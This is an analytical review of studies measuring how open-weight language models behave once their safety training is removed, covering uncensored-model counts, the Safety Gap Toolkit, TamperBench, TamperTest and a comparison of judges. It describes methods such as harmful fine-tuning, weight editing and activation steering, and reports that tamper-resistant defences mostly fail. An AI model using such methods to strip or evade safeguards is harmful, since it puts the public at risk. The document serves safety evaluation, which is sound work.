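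Repackaging affects both the size of Sokhansanj's collection and the choice of the 20 tested models. At least 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories contain GGUF files, the most common format for compressed copies, so the number of distinct safety-removed models must be much lower. If the mix of originals and copies resembled the one 10a Labs found, there would be around 2,400 distinct models. Ten of the 20 tested models came from three accounts that 10a Labs list among the five largest repackagers. The results for those ten therefore reflect alterations made mostly by people other than the account holders, plus any effect of compression.

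Keywords also proved unreliable in the 10a Labs search, where GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the candidates as false positives, meaning models that matched the search but didn't belong. Sokhansanj filtered the 8,608 models by type but did no comparable check for safety removal, so an unknown share of them may still have their safety training intact. The newer count is uncertain too, because 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human labels. 10a Labs also mentions an earlier study by Lin and colleagues that found 11,000 uncensored models with a different method. These totals have different dates and different definitions of a model, so comparing them doesn't measure growth.

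Download counts are also imperfect weights. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time. Many users also get their models elsewhere. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. The documentation mentioned Ollama, which has its own library of models, in 43% of them and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Models from the Dolphin family powered 30% of the applications, but none of the 20 models in Sokhansanj's test belongs to that family.

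The population of uncensored models has also changed since the test. Until November 2025, people were releasing about 89 newly altered models a month, not counting copies. Then a tool automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Roughly 1,500 of the 3,471 source models date from after Sokhansanj closed the collection, and most of those were made with a method that was not available to the makers of the 20 tested models.

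## Compliance multiplied by knowledge in the Safety Gap Toolkit

A model that complies with every harmful request may still be of little use to the person asking, because it may lack the knowledge to answer well. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to account for this by measuring compliance and knowledge separately and multiplying the two. They tested matched pairs of original and altered models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each altered model can be compared with its own parent, unlike most of Sokhansanj's 20 models.

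The researchers started from 11 original models and made up to four versions of each with the safety training removed, three by further training and one by editing the weights. The editing method failed on the smallest Qwen model and gave no usable version of the largest Llama model. They published their software as the Safety Gap Toolkit so that others can run the same comparison.

### A prompt set about weapons and cyber attacks

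Dombrowski and colleagues thought that AdvBench and StrongREJECT focused too much on common crimes. They were more concerned with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, so they compiled a new prompt set on those subjects. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, also the judge in Sokhansanj's preprint, list topics and subtopics and then write open-ended questions about each. They then ran the questions through Llama Guard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, and removed those it classified as safe. That left 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cyber attacks.

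The question set is large for this field. Even at a compliance rate of 50%, where sampling error is greatest, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points for biology and 4 for cyber attacks. Results for the three subjects appear separately, so the larger number of cyber questions doesn't affect the results for the other two.

The quality of the questions is harder to assess, because a model wrote them, a classifier filtered them, and the published procedure includes no human review. One of the six printed examples is a chemistry question about treating a poisoning. Llama Guard gave it a harm score of 0.68, and scores for the six range from 0.65 to 0.93. A model that answers such a question has complied, but its answer may not be very dangerous.

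StrongREJECT contains only requests that leading models refused. Dombrowski and colleagues didn't limit their set this way, so a model's compliance rate can have almost any value before its safety training is removed.

### An unstated cut-off

The judge was the StrongREJECT evaluator, which rates how specific and convincing each response is. Dombrowski and colleagues write that it determined whether the model complied or refused, but they don't give a cut-off for its score. They could have used its refusal label alone, applied a cut-off to the score, or averaged the scores. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), for example, treats the score as a scale from refusal to compliance.

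The published compliance rates are probably shares of responses with a yes-or-no label, rather than average scores. Two of the edited models have a biology compliance rate of 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. An average score would have to be at least 0.995 to round to 100%. Each of the 283 responses receives two ratings out of 5, and lowering one rating by a point takes 0.125 off that response's score. At most 11 of the 566 ratings could therefore be a 4, and the rest would have to be a 5. Even a generous judge would be unlikely to give so many top marks.

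Evaluators still have to choose whether to define compliance by the refusal label or by a cut-off score. A vague answer rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25. It counts as compliance under the judge's refusal label, or if any score above 0 is enough, but not if the cut-off is 0.5.

The compliance rate measures competence as well as willingness, even before it is multiplied by knowledge. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, as reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge should count a response as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help the user. A small model that tries to help but produces only generalities can therefore receive the same label as one that declines.

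The judge also errs in the other direction, scoring harmless responses slightly above zero. Souly and colleagues found that the rubric-based judge gave an average of 0.039, and the trained one 0.035, to responses that people had scored as completely harmless. A compliance rate of 2% or 3% for an original model could therefore be mostly judging error, though an error of that size hardly matters when the rate after safety removal is above 50%.

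### Compliance before and after removal

The table gives compliance rates on the biology questions. The "further training" column shows the version that Dombrowski and colleagues use in their main chart.

| Model | Original | After further training | After editing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 81% | 100% |
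| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | none |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | none |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 98% |

Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the change in Llama models as a rise in compliance from under 5% to as much as 95%, except for Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often before removal. In their table, however, only four of the 11 original models are under 5%, all of them Llama models, and several edited models are above 95%. Llama 3.1 70B complied even more often than 3.3 before removal, at 39%, but they left it out of the charts because, they say, its points overlap with those of 3.3.

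The original Qwen models complied with between 20% and 75% of the biology questions. Alibaba had reported low compliance for these models on other subjects. Both results can be correct, since safety training that covers ordinary crime may not cover questions about pathogens.

Qwen 2.5 0.5B complied less often after further training, in all three versions and on all three subjects. The original model rarely refused, so there was hardly any safety training to remove. The further-trained models also gave worse answers to harmless questions, so the judge may have labelled more of their attempts as refusals because they contained nothing useful.

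These pairs help answer whether larger models comply more once their safety training is removed, which Sokhansanj's sample couldn't settle. Among the edited Llama models, compliance rose from 67% at 1 billion parameters to 98% at 8 billion, leaving almost no room for a further increase. Every edited model with at least 7 billion parameters complied with 98% or more of the biology questions. Sokhansanj's altered models all had more than 7 billion parameters, yet their compliance rates varied widely, so the differences probably come from something other than size, such as how well each person removed the safety training.

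### What the models know and how well they write

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with four options per question. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security write questions about knowledge that precedes, is close to, or is part of what an attacker would need. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, so the published ones are fairly harmless in themselves. The test has 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper and 4,157 in another version.

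Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to A, B, C and D as the first token of its response, and took the most probable letter as its answer. This method doesn't require the model to write out an answer, so even a model that would have refused receives a knowledge score.

Biology accuracy among the original Llama models rose with size, from 57% at 1 billion parameters to 85% at 405 billion. Removing the safety training barely changed it. The altered versions in the table stayed within 2 points of the originals, except for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which fell by 6 points. Some of the other further-trained versions lost more, including a version of Qwen 2.5 72B that fell from 63% to 54% on the cyber questions.

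The quality of open-ended answers was more easily damaged. The researchers gave each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, rate the answers. They report that further training typically lowered quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. In the published Llama figures, quality fell by 5 to 23 points. Editing the weights changed quality by at most 2 points in the Llama models and lowered it by 5 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

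In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a 2025 post on FAR.AI's website, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues describe quality as independent of truthfulness, so a fluent wrong answer can get a high rating. The ratings still reveal damage that the multiple-choice test missed, since choosing a letter is much easier than writing a coherent answer. The further-trained Llama 3.1 8B kept its biology accuracy of 73%, but its quality rating fell from 93% to 70%.

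### The product and the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the compliance rate $C$ by the WMDP accuracy $A$ to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the change in this product after the safety training is removed:

$$E=C\times A,\qquad \text{safety gap}=E_{\text{removed}}-E_{\text{original}}.$$

For Llama 3.2 1B, the original scores $0.02\times0.57\approx0.01$ on biology and the further-trained version scores $0.58\times0.57\approx0.33$, a gap of 0.32. For Llama 3.1 405B, the original scores $0.03\times0.85\approx0.03$ and the further-trained version scores $0.80\times0.85=0.68$, a gap of 0.65. The gap doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest. Measured proportionally, a little over half of the increase in the further-trained versions' scores comes from higher accuracy and the rest from higher compliance.

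Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. The smallest and largest models support this, but those in between don't quite fit. The gap is 0.45 at 3 billion parameters, 0.53 at 8 billion and 0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 0.34, hardly more than for the 1-billion-parameter model. The altered 70B models score higher than the altered 8B model on compliance multiplied by knowledge, and their gap is smaller only because the original 70B models already complied fairly often.

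Poor safety training thus makes the gap smaller, which is misleading if the gap is read as a measure of danger. Among the edited Qwen models, the gap grows from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 72 billion. The edited models' own scores rise much less, from 0.60 to 0.82. Most of the growth in the gap comes from the original models, whose compliance falls from 75% to 21%. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the gap is negative (−0.15).

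The figure $E_{\text{removed}}$ measures what an attacker could get from a downloaded model. The safety gap is how far a test of the original model alone would understate that figure. The Llama gap results are striking because the original 1B and 405B models look almost equally harmless.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random on a four-choice test gets about a quarter of the answers right. If it also complies with every request, its effective dangerous capability is 0.25. The edited Llama 3.2 1B scores $0.71\times0.36\approx0.26$ on cyber attacks, which is about the same.

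A standard correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share $K$ of the answers, its accuracy is $A=K+(1-K)/4$, which gives

$$K=\frac{A-0.25}{0.75}.$$

An accuracy of 55% becomes 40%, while 85% becomes 80%. The correction takes more from weak models, since a larger part of their accuracy comes from guessing. Applied to the two further-trained Llama models, it gives:

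| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 58% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 57% | 85% |
| Accuracy corrected for chance | 43% | 80% |
| Effective dangerous capability | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| The same, with corrected accuracy | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The larger model now scores 2.6 times as high as the smaller one instead of 2.1 times. The edited 1B model's score on cyber attacks falls from 0.26 to 0.10.

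Even this correction is probably too small, because WMDP's four-choice biology questions can be guessed correctly more than 25% of the time. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, and also that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the possible answers without the questions, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time.

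Not all of that success is guesswork, because a model with some knowledge of biology may recognise the only true statement among the four options. But the success does make an accuracy of 57% weak evidence of knowledge. If a model without the relevant knowledge always chose the longest answer, the baseline would be 46%, and the corrected accuracies would be about 20% for the 1B model and 72% for the 405B model. The larger model's effective dangerous capability would then be almost five times the smaller one's. Nobody has shown that small Llama models guess in this way, so the calculation only shows how sensitive the comparison is to the baseline.

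O'Brien and colleagues addressed the problem by dropping the 405 biology questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. One of their own models, with 6.9 billion parameters and no safeguards, scored 53% on the full test and 43% on the remaining questions. After correction for chance, those scores give knowledge estimates of 37% and 24%. Some of the dropped questions may simply have been easy, so the 24% estimate could be too low. *BenchMarker* (2026) found the same pattern in other multiple-choice tests, where models scored much higher on items they could solve from the options alone.

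The lowest Llama scores are therefore the least reliable. A higher guessing baseline reduces every score, but it reduces small models' scores by a larger proportion, which strengthens the conclusion that larger altered models are more capable.

### Does harmless knowledge carry over?

Using the product also requires assuming that a model can answer harmful questions about as accurately as harmless ones. Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish, then tested two models, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, on them. Each model was about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after training intended to remove dangerous knowledge.

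With 122 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The withheld questions were also multiple choice. The results show that models that know more harmless facts also tend to know more sensitive ones, but a person planning an attack would need a model to write out and connect many steps. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to do that. They consider a low score more informative, since a model that doesn't know the basic facts probably can't help much.

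Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the product overstates what models can do if they are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. A direct test would pair realistic dangerous requests with correct answers written by experts, and check each response for both compliance and accuracy. They knew of no such test, and thought publishing one could create a serious security risk because the answers would help an attacker. For the same reason, their own prompt set contains questions but no answers. They suggest that researchers could build private sets and run them through the toolkit.

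It isn't entirely clear how much the compliance and knowledge questions overlap. According to the paper, a model wrote the compliance prompts from its own list of topics. In their post about the toolkit, Dombrowski and colleagues instead say they took WMDP biology questions that Llama Guard had labelled dangerous and made them open-ended. If the post is right, the two scores concern some of the same facts, and multiplying them makes more sense. The paper's account is probably the better guide to the published results, because it is more detailed and covers all three subjects.

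There is a mathematical assumption too. Suppose that $c_i$ is 1 if the model complies with request $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if it knows the correct answer. The share of requests for which both are true is

$$\overline{c\,a}=\bar c\,\bar a+\operatorname{Cov}(c,a).$$

The product of the two averages gives the correct share only if the covariance is zero, meaning that the model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Compliance and knowledge are measured on different questions, so nobody can calculate the covariance from the published results.

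The overlap between compliance and accuracy matters most for models with mid-range scores. The further-trained Llama 3.2 1B complies with 58% of requests and has an accuracy of 57%. The product is 33%, but the share of requests that it both complies with and answers correctly could be anywhere from 15% to 57%, depending on the overlap. The possible range is 65% to 80% for the 405B model and only 72% to 74% for the edited 8B model, which almost always complies.

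The covariance is more likely positive than negative, because the judge can label an empty answer as a refusal, and models give more empty answers on subjects they know little about. The product then penalises a weak model twice for the same ignorance, through both compliance and accuracy. This error would make small models look less capable than they are, whereas lucky guesses make them look more capable. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

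### Which altered version counts?

Each original model has several altered versions, and the safety gap depends on which one is used to calculate it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is 0.53 with the further-trained version in the main chart and 0.73 with the edited version. Both versions came from the same weights and answered the same questions. The 0.20 difference is as large as the difference between the further-trained 1B and 8B models.

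Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that they studied only two model families, whose original models had ordinary safety training. Models built to resist tampering might have a smaller gap, although the researchers note that later work found such defences fairly brittle. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering, which would require searching many altered versions of the model.

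Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model, has only further-trained versions and no edited one. The further-trained versions were made with a somewhat different set-up from the one used for the smaller models, and the most compliant of them answered 80% of the biology questions. The edited versions of the 8B model and both 70B models answered at least 98%. If an edited 405B model did the same without losing any knowledge, its effective dangerous capability would be between 0.83 and 0.85, well above the published 0.68.

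## The worst result over many attempts in TamperBench

Dombrowski and colleagues made at most four altered versions of each model, and an attacker who kept trying might have produced a more harmful one. To look for such versions, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, altered each of 21 open-weight models about 320 times. They reported each model's highest harmfulness score among the versions that kept most of their general ability. In the paper's version for KDD 2026, a data mining conference, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

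### Forty attempts for each kind of alteration

TamperBench covers nine ways of altering a model. Six train the model further on harmful material, two train it further on harmless text, and one changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. The harmless training represents cases where developers accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes. TamperBench does not include direct editing of the weights, the method that gave Dombrowski and colleagues their most compliant models.

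For each kind of further training, a program makes 40 attempts on each model. In each attempt, it uses the results of any earlier attempts to choose settings, trains the model, and averages the StrongREJECT scores of the model's responses to harmful requests. It also measures the model's accuracy on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects with up to ten options per question. After the last attempt, the program discards every version that has lost more than 10% of the original model's MMLU-Pro accuracy and keeps the most harmful of the rest.

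Let $h_{a,t}$ be the average StrongREJECT score after attempt $t$ at alteration $a$, $u_{a,t}$ the altered model's MMLU-Pro accuracy, and $u_0$ the original model's. The result for one kind of alteration is

$$H_a=\max_{t:\;u_{a,t}\,\ge\,0.9\,u_0} h_{a,t}.$$

Hossain and colleagues then summarise each model with two figures, where $M$ is the set of malicious alterations:

$$\text{worst case}=\max_a H_a,\qquad \text{malicious average}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a\in M}H_a .$$

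In the malicious average, each $H_a$ that comes from a search is the best of up to 40 results rather than an average over them, so a typical single attempt would score lower.

Both figures depend on StrongREJECT's requests. To check how similar the results would be with other prompt sets, TamperBench compared score changes across 48 combinations of model and alteration. The changes on StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with those on the Safety Gap prompts, and 0.54 with those on the prompts of Qi and colleagues. Alterations that raised one score usually raised the others, but their ranking by size of increase differed between prompt sets.

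### Scores by model

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* is a little too broad in describing the 21 models as among the most popular and reporting that all of them could be tampered with despite their built-in safeguards. Eight of the 21 are base models, which their developers had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they had few safeguards to remove. Another five are variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist alteration. The remaining eight are ordinary instruction-trained releases from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

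The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gives both summary figures for four models with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Malicious average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The worst cases are within 0.09 of one another, and Hossain and colleagues weren't sure that such differences were statistically significant. The families differed more clearly after harmless training, which left the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B with an average of 0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.62 for the Llama 3 8B variants.

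A high final score doesn't always mean that the alteration changed much. The instruction-trained Mistral 7B scored 0.65 before any alteration and 0.89 in its worst case, a rise of 0.24. The base version of Mistral 7B started at 0.33. The researchers read some of its responses and concluded that the lower score probably came from poor instruction-following rather than refusal. When a base model's score rises after further training, the model may only have learned to answer questions.

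For the KDD version, Hossain and colleagues scored the responses with two judges, GPT-4o mini with the StrongREJECT rubric and the small Gemma model that Souly and colleagues had trained. These malicious averages come from the Gemma judge's scores.

| Family and size | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
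| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After alteration, instruction-trained Llama models are more harmful than base Llama models, while instruction-trained Qwen models are less harmful than base Qwen models. The separate parts of the StrongREJECT score suggest why. The altered Llama models refused about equally often with or without instruction training, but the instruction-trained ones wrote better answers to harmful requests. A compliance rate would have shown little of this difference. The instruction-trained Qwen models refused more often after alteration than the base models did, and their answers were also worse.

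Comparisons between families are less reliable. The Llama 3 8B base model had the lowest average of the four 8B models in February but has the second highest in the KDD figures. Hossain and colleagues changed the training material between the two sets of results, and the Gemma judge may also account for some of the shift.

### Why a maximum needs a fixed number of attempts

Suppose five attempts at altering one model score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who tried all five and kept the most harmful result would get the maximum, 0.9, whereas picking one at random would give the mean, 0.46, on average.

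For a developer deciding whether to release the weights, the maximum is usually more relevant than the mean, because one person who finds the 0.9 version can upload it for everyone else to download. The mean is more useful for questions about what already exists. For example, Sokhansanj's 80% describes what a user might find on Hugging Face, but it is not an upper limit on what a determined person could make.

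A maximum, unlike a mean, tends to rise with the number of attempts. The table shows what happens when an evaluator tries only some of the five settings, chosen at random.

| Settings tried | Expected mean | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

For example, two settings can be chosen from the five in ten ways. Four of these pairs have a maximum of 0.9, three have 0.5, two have 0.4 and one has 0.3, so the average maximum is 0.62. If one team tried two settings on a model and another tried all five on an identical copy, the second copy would, on average, look much less safe.

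The formula for repeated draws from one model also applies to repeated attempts at altering it. If 5% of possible settings give a score above some level, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of finding at least one such setting, and 40 attempts have an 87% chance. A search that uses the results of earlier attempts should usually find one in fewer attempts.

Hossain and colleagues therefore gave every kind of further training the same 40 attempts on every model. They ran the method that changes a model's internal activity only once per model, with settings from earlier work, because each run took so much computation. In the February results, this method raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method may be weaker, but one would also expect a single attempt to raise harmfulness less than the best of 40.

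An equal number of attempts doesn't guarantee a thorough search. In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best scores rose from about 0.63 in 70 attempts with a small training set to about 0.7 in 70 attempts with a larger one. Between February and August, TamperBench also enlarged the training sets for most alterations and allowed longer training, and the lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from just over 0.68 to just over 0.74. Every published maximum is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could reach. It is also slightly inflated by luck, since the search favours versions that happened to do well on these particular requests. Retesting the top-scoring versions on new requests would probably lower some scores.

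### Models built to resist alteration

The mean and the maximum diverged most for the five protected variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the February results, one of them, Triplet, had a malicious average of about 0.52, compared with 0.77 for the unprotected model, but its worst case was about 0.87, compared with 0.88. Most kinds of alteration worked less well on Triplet, but at least one worked almost as well as the most effective one did on the unprotected model. An attacker would have had to search longer to find it, but would have ended up with a model about as harmful.

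The *TamperBench* abstract for a 2026 workshop calls Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". By August, the KDD abstract described current defences as largely failing. The KDD version lists CRL, apparently the same model under a new name, with a malicious average of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the unprotected model. A stronger search removed most of the apparent benefit, unless the change of judge explains the difference.

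The other notable case is TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of steps of further training. In the KDD results TAR's malicious average was only 0.41, far below the unprotected model's 0.76, yet its worst case was above 0.74 like everyone else's. (The February version puts TAR's worst case 0.21 below the unprotected model's 0.88. That gives 0.67, although the same version says that every model with more than a billion parameters exceeded 0.77, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

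TAR's protection also weakens the model's general abilities. Before any tampering, the TAR model answers only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while the other four protected variants answer at least 40% correctly. Part of the loss comes from formatting, since 22% of its responses left out the letter of the chosen option. When a language model graded the responses by their content, accuracy rose to 24%, which is still poor on a test where guessing gets roughly 10%. TAR's low harmfulness score may therefore partly reflect incompetence, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague answers.

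Hossain and colleagues connect these results to an observation by Casper and colleagues that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. But when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. People testing their own defence may search less hard for its weak points, which would make the worst result they find look reassuring.

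### How much lost ability to permit

Without a limit on lost ability, the search can pick a useless model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B under one kind of further training had lost about 41 percentage points of MMLU-Pro accuracy. In the February results, the accuracy of ReFAT, a protected Llama variant, fell from 40% to zero. Zero is worse than guessing, so ReFAT had probably stopped producing answers in a readable form. These models still got high StrongREJECT scores, because the judge may reward a convincing answer even when it is wrong.

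The limit can also change which of two models looks safer. Imagine that the search finds three altered versions of each:

- Model A scores 0.75 after losing 5% of its ability, 0.78 after losing 15%, and 0.92 after losing 90%.
- Model B scores 0.65 after losing 8%, 0.85 after losing 18%, and 0.88 after losing 60%.

| Permitted loss | Model A | Model B | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
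| 20% | 0.78 | 0.85 | B |
| No limit | 0.92 | 0.88 | A |

An effect like this probably influences the real rankings. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, the scores of Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B rose most noticeably. These two have the lowest malicious averages of the instruction-trained Qwen models in the table above. They seem to resist alteration partly because altering them tends to damage them, so an attacker who accepted more damage would find them less resistant. In the February version, Triplet's score also rose by at least 0.10 when the limit went to 20%.

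No single limit is obviously correct. Someone who wants help with a hard technical problem needs a nearly intact model, but someone who wants a thousand fraudulent emails could accept a good deal of damage. It therefore makes sense to report results at several limits, as Hossain and colleagues do with 10%, 20% and no limit.

The limit is relative to each model's starting accuracy. Llama 3 8B Instruct starts at about 44%, so it may lose up to 4.4 percentage points. The February tests used 140 MMLU-Pro questions, so 4.4 points is about six questions, while the 95% margin of error for a single accuracy is about 8 points. The KDD tests used 560 questions, which cuts that margin to about 4 points. A paired comparison may have a smaller error, but an attempt near the limit can still pass or fail by chance. The limit also ignores any accuracy a protected model lost to the protection itself. A version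 of TAR passes if its accuracy stays within 10% of TAR's starting 18%, even though the unprotected model started above 40%.

MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable single test of ability. In the 28 combinations of model and alteration where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Dombrowski and colleagues used, also tended to fall, but by less. Multiplying compliance by WMDP accuracy, as they did, would therefore miss some of the damage that a limit based on MMLU-Pro would detect.

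### Following the whole course of an alteration

TamperBench compares each finished version with the original. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measured models repeatedly while they trained them on biological material. They call their summary the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt .$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the last one. $S(t)$, the safety score, is the model's error rate on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology. $C(t)$, the capability score, is its mean accuracy on three general tests. A high value means that, for most of the training, the model did badly on the biology questions and well on the general tests.

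The training lasted 500 steps, with a test at the start and after every 100, so the integral comes from six points. Taken literally, an integral over 500 steps could be as large as 500, but the published values run from 0.145 to 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed must have rescaled the training time to run from 0 to 1, which makes the integral an average of $S\times C$ over the whole course. Joining the six points with straight lines gives

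$$\text{TRI}\approx\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{S_kC_k+S_{k+1}C_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Suppose two hypothetical models both keep a capability of 0.6 while their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The first model's safety stays at 0.7 until step 400 and falls to 0.3 by step 500, while the second's falls to 0.3 by step 100 and stays there. A before-and-after comparison gives identical results for both, but their integrals are 0.40 and 0.20. An attacker would need several times as much training to bring the first model's safety down to 0.3.

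Dahlgren and Muhamed measured models during training and found that they did not degrade steadily and sometimes recovered for a while. An attacker can save a copy at any point, so the model's state at the last step isn't necessarily the one that matters. TamperBench partly covers this by trying different lengths of training, but it doesn't report how a model changes during training.

Safety and capability are multiplied inside the integral so that a model scores high only when it is safe and capable at the same time. Suppose a model has a safety score of 0.9 and a capability score of 0.1 for the first half of training, and the reverse for the second half. Both scores average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, but the integral is only 0.09.

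TamperTest doesn't measure compliance, however. It sends no harmful requests, so a model that has never refused anything can do well if it knows little biology. A model could have a high integral and still help with every fraud request in StrongREJECT. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini ranked first of the 11 models, at 0.358, with no special protection. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data may be the reason.

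TAR came last, at 0.145 in the published ranking and 0.161 in the text, because its average capability was only 0.144. Its average safety score of 0.917 means that it got only 8% of four-choice questions right. A model that lacked the knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing, for a safety score near 0.75. TAR's score is probably higher than that because the grading program couldn't read some of its responses as answers, the same fault that Hossain and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro.

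Small differences in the integral mean little. The best protected Llama model scored 0.321 and the unprotected one 0.316, but they aren't a matched pair, because the first derives from Llama 3 and the second is Llama 3.1. Changing one training setting moved the unprotected model's integral by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models. Each test also had only 100 questions, and Dahlgren and Muhamed did not search for the most damaging settings as Hossain and colleagues did. TamperTest's 100-step spacing is too coarse to distinguish a collapse at step 5 from one at step 95, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* notes that a few steps of training can remove ordinary refusal training.

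## The same responses under different judges and prompt sets

Hossain and colleagues changed both the training material and the judge between the two versions of TamperBench, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the difference came from the judge. Measuring that requires giving the same stored responses to several judges. Young (2026) did this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* for 74 models and about 72,000 responses to harmful requests.

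Young asked whether newer open-weight models keep more of their refusals than older ones when someone tries to remove those refusals. The study compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs: two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from Mistral Small, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Young altered each of the ten originals in four or five ways, producing 42 altered models. Because an alteration could change behaviour on harmless prompts only up to a cap, some of the 42 still refused most harmful requests. The study also includes 22 other models: eight that other people had altered and published, ten repeats and four controls.

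Every model received the same 972 requests: 313 from StrongREJECT, 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, 159 from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench, and 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled from other public collections. Each model generated one response per request, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens.

The main judge was WildGuard, a trained classifier that labels whether each response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. The HarmBench classifier labels only harm. Young also used Qwen3Guard, another trained classifier, and a list of 33 keywords.

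### Not refused, or harmful?

The table gives mean compliance rates under four definitions. For the two harm labels, the altered models' figures are averages of the rates Young published for each model.

| What counts as compliance | 10 originals | 42 altered models | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: not a refusal | 19.8% | 68.5% | 49 |
| Keyword list: no keyword in the full response | 17.2% | 60.1% | 43 |
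| HarmBench classifier: harmful | 16.0% | 51.8% | 36 |
| WildGuard: harmful | 5.9% | 38.6% | 33 |

The responses are the same in every row. Most of the spread comes from answers that are not refusals but that the classifiers don't label harmful. One altered version of Gemma 4 refused only 0.6% of the requests, yet the HarmBench classifier labelled 80.9% of its responses harmful and WildGuard labelled 65.2%.

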